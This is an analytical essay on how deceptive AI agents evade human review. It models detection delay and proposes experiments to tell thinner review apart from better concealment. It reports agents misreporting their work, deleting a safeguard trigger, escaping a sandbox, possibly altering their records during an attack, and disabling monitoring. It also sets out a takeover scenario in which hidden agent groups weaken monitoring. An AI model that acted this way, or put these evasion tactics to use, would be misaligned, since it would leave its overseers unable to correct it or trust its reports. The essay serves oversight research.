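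Cotra also argues that agents' ordinary sloppiness would help a deceptive agent, because someone who noticed a contradiction might put it down to another careless mistake. If 95 of every 100 contradictions were honest errors, a reviewer who investigated them all would find only five that were deliberate. The reviewer might reasonably stop investigating, and then miss deception even after seeing evidence of it.

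The investigators faced a version of this problem themselves, because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but Platformer quotes their report as saying "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred."

The investigation supports both sides. On their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators couldn't form a clear picture. On the second, they traced random messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the transcripts they had been given covered only about 30% of the agents on the message board. They understood the agents' main projects only on the third visit, with transcripts that covered over 90% of the activity. More thorough review therefore uncovered a great deal that a quicker look had missed. But if the agents had succeeded in altering their records,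 a third visit might have revealed much less. This is why Cotra says the attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

### Dividing up the delay

The formula for the average detection delay, k(1/d − 1/2), gives one way to compare the two causes. Suppose people used to check an agent every 10 actions and catch half of its falsehoods each time, but now check every 100 actions and catch a quarter.

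| Average delay in actions | Detection rate 0.5 | Detection rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| A check every 10 actions | 15 | 35 |
| A check every 100 actions | 150 | 350 |

The delay rises from 15 actions to 350. Less frequent checks multiply it by 10, and weaker detection multiplies it by 2.33. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, less frequent checks account for 73% of the growth and weaker detection for 27%.

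If we counted extra actions instead, the answer would depend on which change came first. The drop in density would account for 135 of the 335 extra actions (40%) if it came first, but 315 (94%) if the drop in detection came first. The logarithmic split is the same in either order.

But the 73% depends entirely on the numbers in the example, and nobody has measured the real ones. If the detection rate had fallen to about 6.5%, the two shares would be equal. At 2%, the delay would be 4,950 actions, and review density would account for only 40%. So someone who believes that agents are becoming very good at hiding things could accept the formula and still reject the conclusion.

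Concealment doesn't necessarily account for all of the 27%, either. Habituation, which is part of thinner review, also lowers the detection rate. If it caused half of the fall in detection, measured on the same logarithmic scale, thinner review as a whole would account for about 87% of the growth. Complexity can lower detection too. For example, the Hugging Face investigators struggled to understand misconduct that the agents had mostly not tried to hide from people.

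Crashes, failed tests or complaints can also reveal a falsehood. If they would do so after 50 actions on average without any review, the same changes in density and detection raise the delay only from about 12 actions to 44.

If a more skilful agent both halves the detection rate and avoids every outside sign of trouble, the fall in density and the agent's improvement together raise the delay from 12 actions to 350. If density falls first, the delay passes through 38, and density accounts for 35% of the growth on the logarithmic scale. If the agent improves first, the delay passes through 35, and density accounts for 68%. Even the logarithmic split now depends on the order, because each change multiplies the delay by more once the other has happened.

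All these shares also measure delay, not harm. A short-lived falsehood about whether a backup exists could do more damage than a long-lived one about the wording of a help page.

### How each cause feeds the other

People sensibly review agents less closely when the agents seem reliable. But they judge reliability partly by the failures they catch, so an agent that hides its failures will seem reliable sooner.

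Suppose two agents each give one false report a week, and a team relaxes its review of any agent that goes four weeks without being caught. Reviewers catch half of the first agent's false reports and a tenth of the second's. The first agent has about a 6% chance of going uncaught for its first four weeks, while the second has about a 66% chance. The second agent is no more honest, but it is about ten times as likely to get lighter review after those four weeks.

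In this case, better concealment caused the review to thin out. Someone who later studied the team's records might blame thin review instead, because they would see that checks became rarer and falsehoods lasted longer.

Thin review can also produce better concealment. Besides the training loop in which tired users approve whatever reads well, Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk from models that learn which failures people are likely to notice. An agent that can predict what a reviewer won't inspect can put its problems there, even if it couldn't fool a careful reader. How well an agent conceals problems therefore depends partly on the reviewer's habits, and the same trick might fail completely in a team that checks different things.

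Cotra warns about a similar effect inside AI companies. When a monitor catches agents cheating in training, a company may be tempted to delete those runs and carry on. Training would then continue to reward the cheating that the monitor missed.

Suppose 100 training runs involve cheating, half of it crude and half well hidden. If the monitor catches 90% of the crude cases and 10% of the hidden ones, it misses 5 crude cases and 45 hidden ones, so nine-tenths of the cheating that training still rewards is well hidden. The numbers are only an illustration, and Cotra presents the effect as a hypothesis about training, but it is a plausible way for a weak monitor to produce agents that are harder to monitor. She would rather repair the tasks that invited the cheating, and perhaps restart training from a point before it began.

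Trends over time can't separate the two causes, because both loops would produce fewer checks, longer delays and better-hidden falsehoods. A drop in objections to an agent's work could also mean that the agent has learned what people object to.

### Cheating more often or reaching further

Agents' inclination to cheat could matter more than either thinner review or better deception. If agents produce new falsehoods twenty times as often, as many go undiscovered as if each took twenty times as long to find. In Gray Swan's test, the highest rate of score-chasing was nearly 80 times the lowest. The test compared models from different companies rather than different years, and chasing a score isn't the same as giving a false report. But the result suggests that a user's choice of model could easily matter more than a tenfold change in how often they check it.

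Cotra thinks impossible tasks were an important part of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its problems can't be solved in the intended way, and OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying. Cotra found no particular evidence that a hacking test had simply made the agents more inclined to hack, as some people suspected. She notes that OpenAI also reported an agent breaking out of its sandbox during a biology task that needed a missing tool. If she is right, companies could prevent some cheating by checking that tasks are possible before assigning them.

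This would help less in everyday coding, where the motive is often impatience. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents often called it "pragmatic" to skip a check on a change they considered small. Written rules didn't reliably stop them. In one session, an agent deleted the trigger for a safeguard that had prevented it from editing code it was supposed to leave to other agents.

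Wider permissions mostly affect how much harm each falsehood or harmful action can do. When David Rein played a rogue model inside Anthropic, he found broad permissions and cloud jobs that ran outside the company's monitoring, according to 80,000 Hours. The models were not yet skilled enough to exploit that access fully, so reducing it would have given the company more time before they could.

Wide permissions can also thin out review. A job that runs outside monitoring gets no checks, however attentive the staff are, and an agent with enough access could switch off its own monitor. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* relays a claim by one of Reuters' sources that someone or something had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests of OpenAI's models. Reuters couldn't establish a link to the attack.

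Limits on permissions work even when nobody notices a falsehood, but an agent with very little access can't do much useful work.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effect of less frequent review from the effect of better concealment by changing one while holding the other fixed. They would first randomly assign some reviewers to check an agent every 10 actions and others every 100, with the same model, tasks and permissions. They would then keep the review schedule fixed and replay the same tasks with different models.

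The replay is important because each model in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* had worked on different tasks for different people, so the researchers warn against comparing the models. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which agents evaded monitoring, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. A model that happened to work for that user could look much worse than the others.

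Both comparisons would need planted falsehoods of known difficulty. In the online shop, an easy one would be a report that all tests pass, shown next to output containing "1 skipped". A harder one would have "1 skipped" only in the full log. The hardest would involve rewriting the refund test so that it always passes. If reviewers caught fewer of the same planted falsehoods after a month, the agents' skill at deception couldn't be the reason.

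| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions between checks | Model, tasks, permissions and planted falsehoods | Review density |
| Reviewer's time on the job | Schedule and difficulty of planted falsehoods | Habituation |
| Model | Tasks, permissions and review | Concealment and inclination to cheat |
| Permissions | Model, tasks and review | Harm from wider access |

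The third comparison mixes two causes, so researchers would have to count how many falsehoods each model tells as well as the share that a careful check catches. To count the falsehoods that go undetected, they need tasks with known answers. Impossible tasks would work. For example, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that someone has deliberately deleted.

Researchers would also have to test each level of review with each model, because thin review might matter little with one model and a great deal with another. They could also let one group of reviewers choose their own schedule. If that group cut back on review faster with models that hid their failures better, the experiment would measure how concealment thins review. The randomly assigned groups couldn't show this effect, because their schedules are deliberately set without regard to how the model behaves.

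The part with planted falsehoods would take fairly little work. Researchers would need about 58 in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a detection rate of 50% from one of 25%, under the usual statistical standard. Agents' own falsehoods are much rarer. If 1.8% of sessions contained a severe one, finding 58 would take about 3,200 sessions per model, and someone would have to search them all thoroughly. Harder tasks would produce falsehoods faster but would be less like ordinary work.

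Existing studies supply parts of this design:

- Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no false reports, and it didn't assign testers to different review densities.
- OpenAI measured inclination with an impossible task and concealment by telling models to evade a monitor, but the monitor was automated.
- Turan varied how many requests went to a reviewer, but the reviewer was a formula.

Combining these methods seems feasible. Mitchell and colleagues already recommend planting known errors in agents' output, though they want companies to use the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. They warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on them without reviewing better. Reviewers who expect planted errors might also look harder than usual, so the experiment would probably overstate detection rates in ordinary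 work.

Cotra says that testing whether hacking tasks made the agents more likely to misbehave would require rerunning the setup with other impossible tasks. That may no longer be possible, because OpenAI has barred even its own researchers from using the main model. Cotra understands the legal and public pressure to shut the model down but considers that a mistake, since researchers could have studied it under much tighter security.

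### Everyday losses and catastrophes

An experiment like this would mostly measure ordinary falsehoods, and the answer could be different for disasters. Everyday losses come from a large number of mostly crude cases, such as a skipped test or an invented record of someone's decisions, and more careful review would catch many of them. A single catastrophe could do more harm than all of these cases combined, and the cases that lead to one may be those that careful review misses.

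Suppose ordinary falsehoods cost a company $1 million a year. The company also faces a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster that begins with a well-hidden falsehood, which adds $5 million in expected annual losses. If doubling the checks halves the ordinary losses but prevents only 2% of the disasters, it saves $500,000 in ordinary losses and $100,000 in expected disaster losses. The extra checks could easily be worth paying for, but $5.4 million of the original $6 million in expected losses would remain. These figures are guesses, and ordinary losses could exceed expected disaster losses if the disaster were less costly or less likely.

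Cotra worries about the second kind of loss. She imagines agents starting a rogue deployment inside an AI company. The hidden group recruits newer models as the company trains them, tampers with training data and weakens monitoring, while staff hand over more of their work. She thinks that if agents can't yet set up a hidden group that lasts, they quite likely could within six months unless companies' security improves dramatically. METR's assessment of early 2026 was more reassuring.

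Platformer also quotes Cotra saying that the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her impression of how far agents' behaviour has moved beyond the simpler cheating of six months earlier, not a probability, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. Agents could get halfway and then stall, especially if the remaining steps require them to deceive people who are searching for them.

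This scenario requires both concealment and thin review. A conspicuous rogue group would be found and shut down, as happened on 19 July. Cotra expects the hidden group to go unnoticed partly because the company will be running so many agents legitimately, with so little attention on each. If a catastrophe requires both conditions, preventing either would prevent it, so it makes little sense to ask which adds more to the risk.

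More time would give people more chances to notice a hidden group, as the delay formula assumes. But Cotra doubts that a group would necessarily be caught if it took twice as long to grow. Reviewers might check the same altered records twice as many times and find nothing wrong. They would need evidence the agents couldn't tamper with, such as logs on a separate system that no agent can access.
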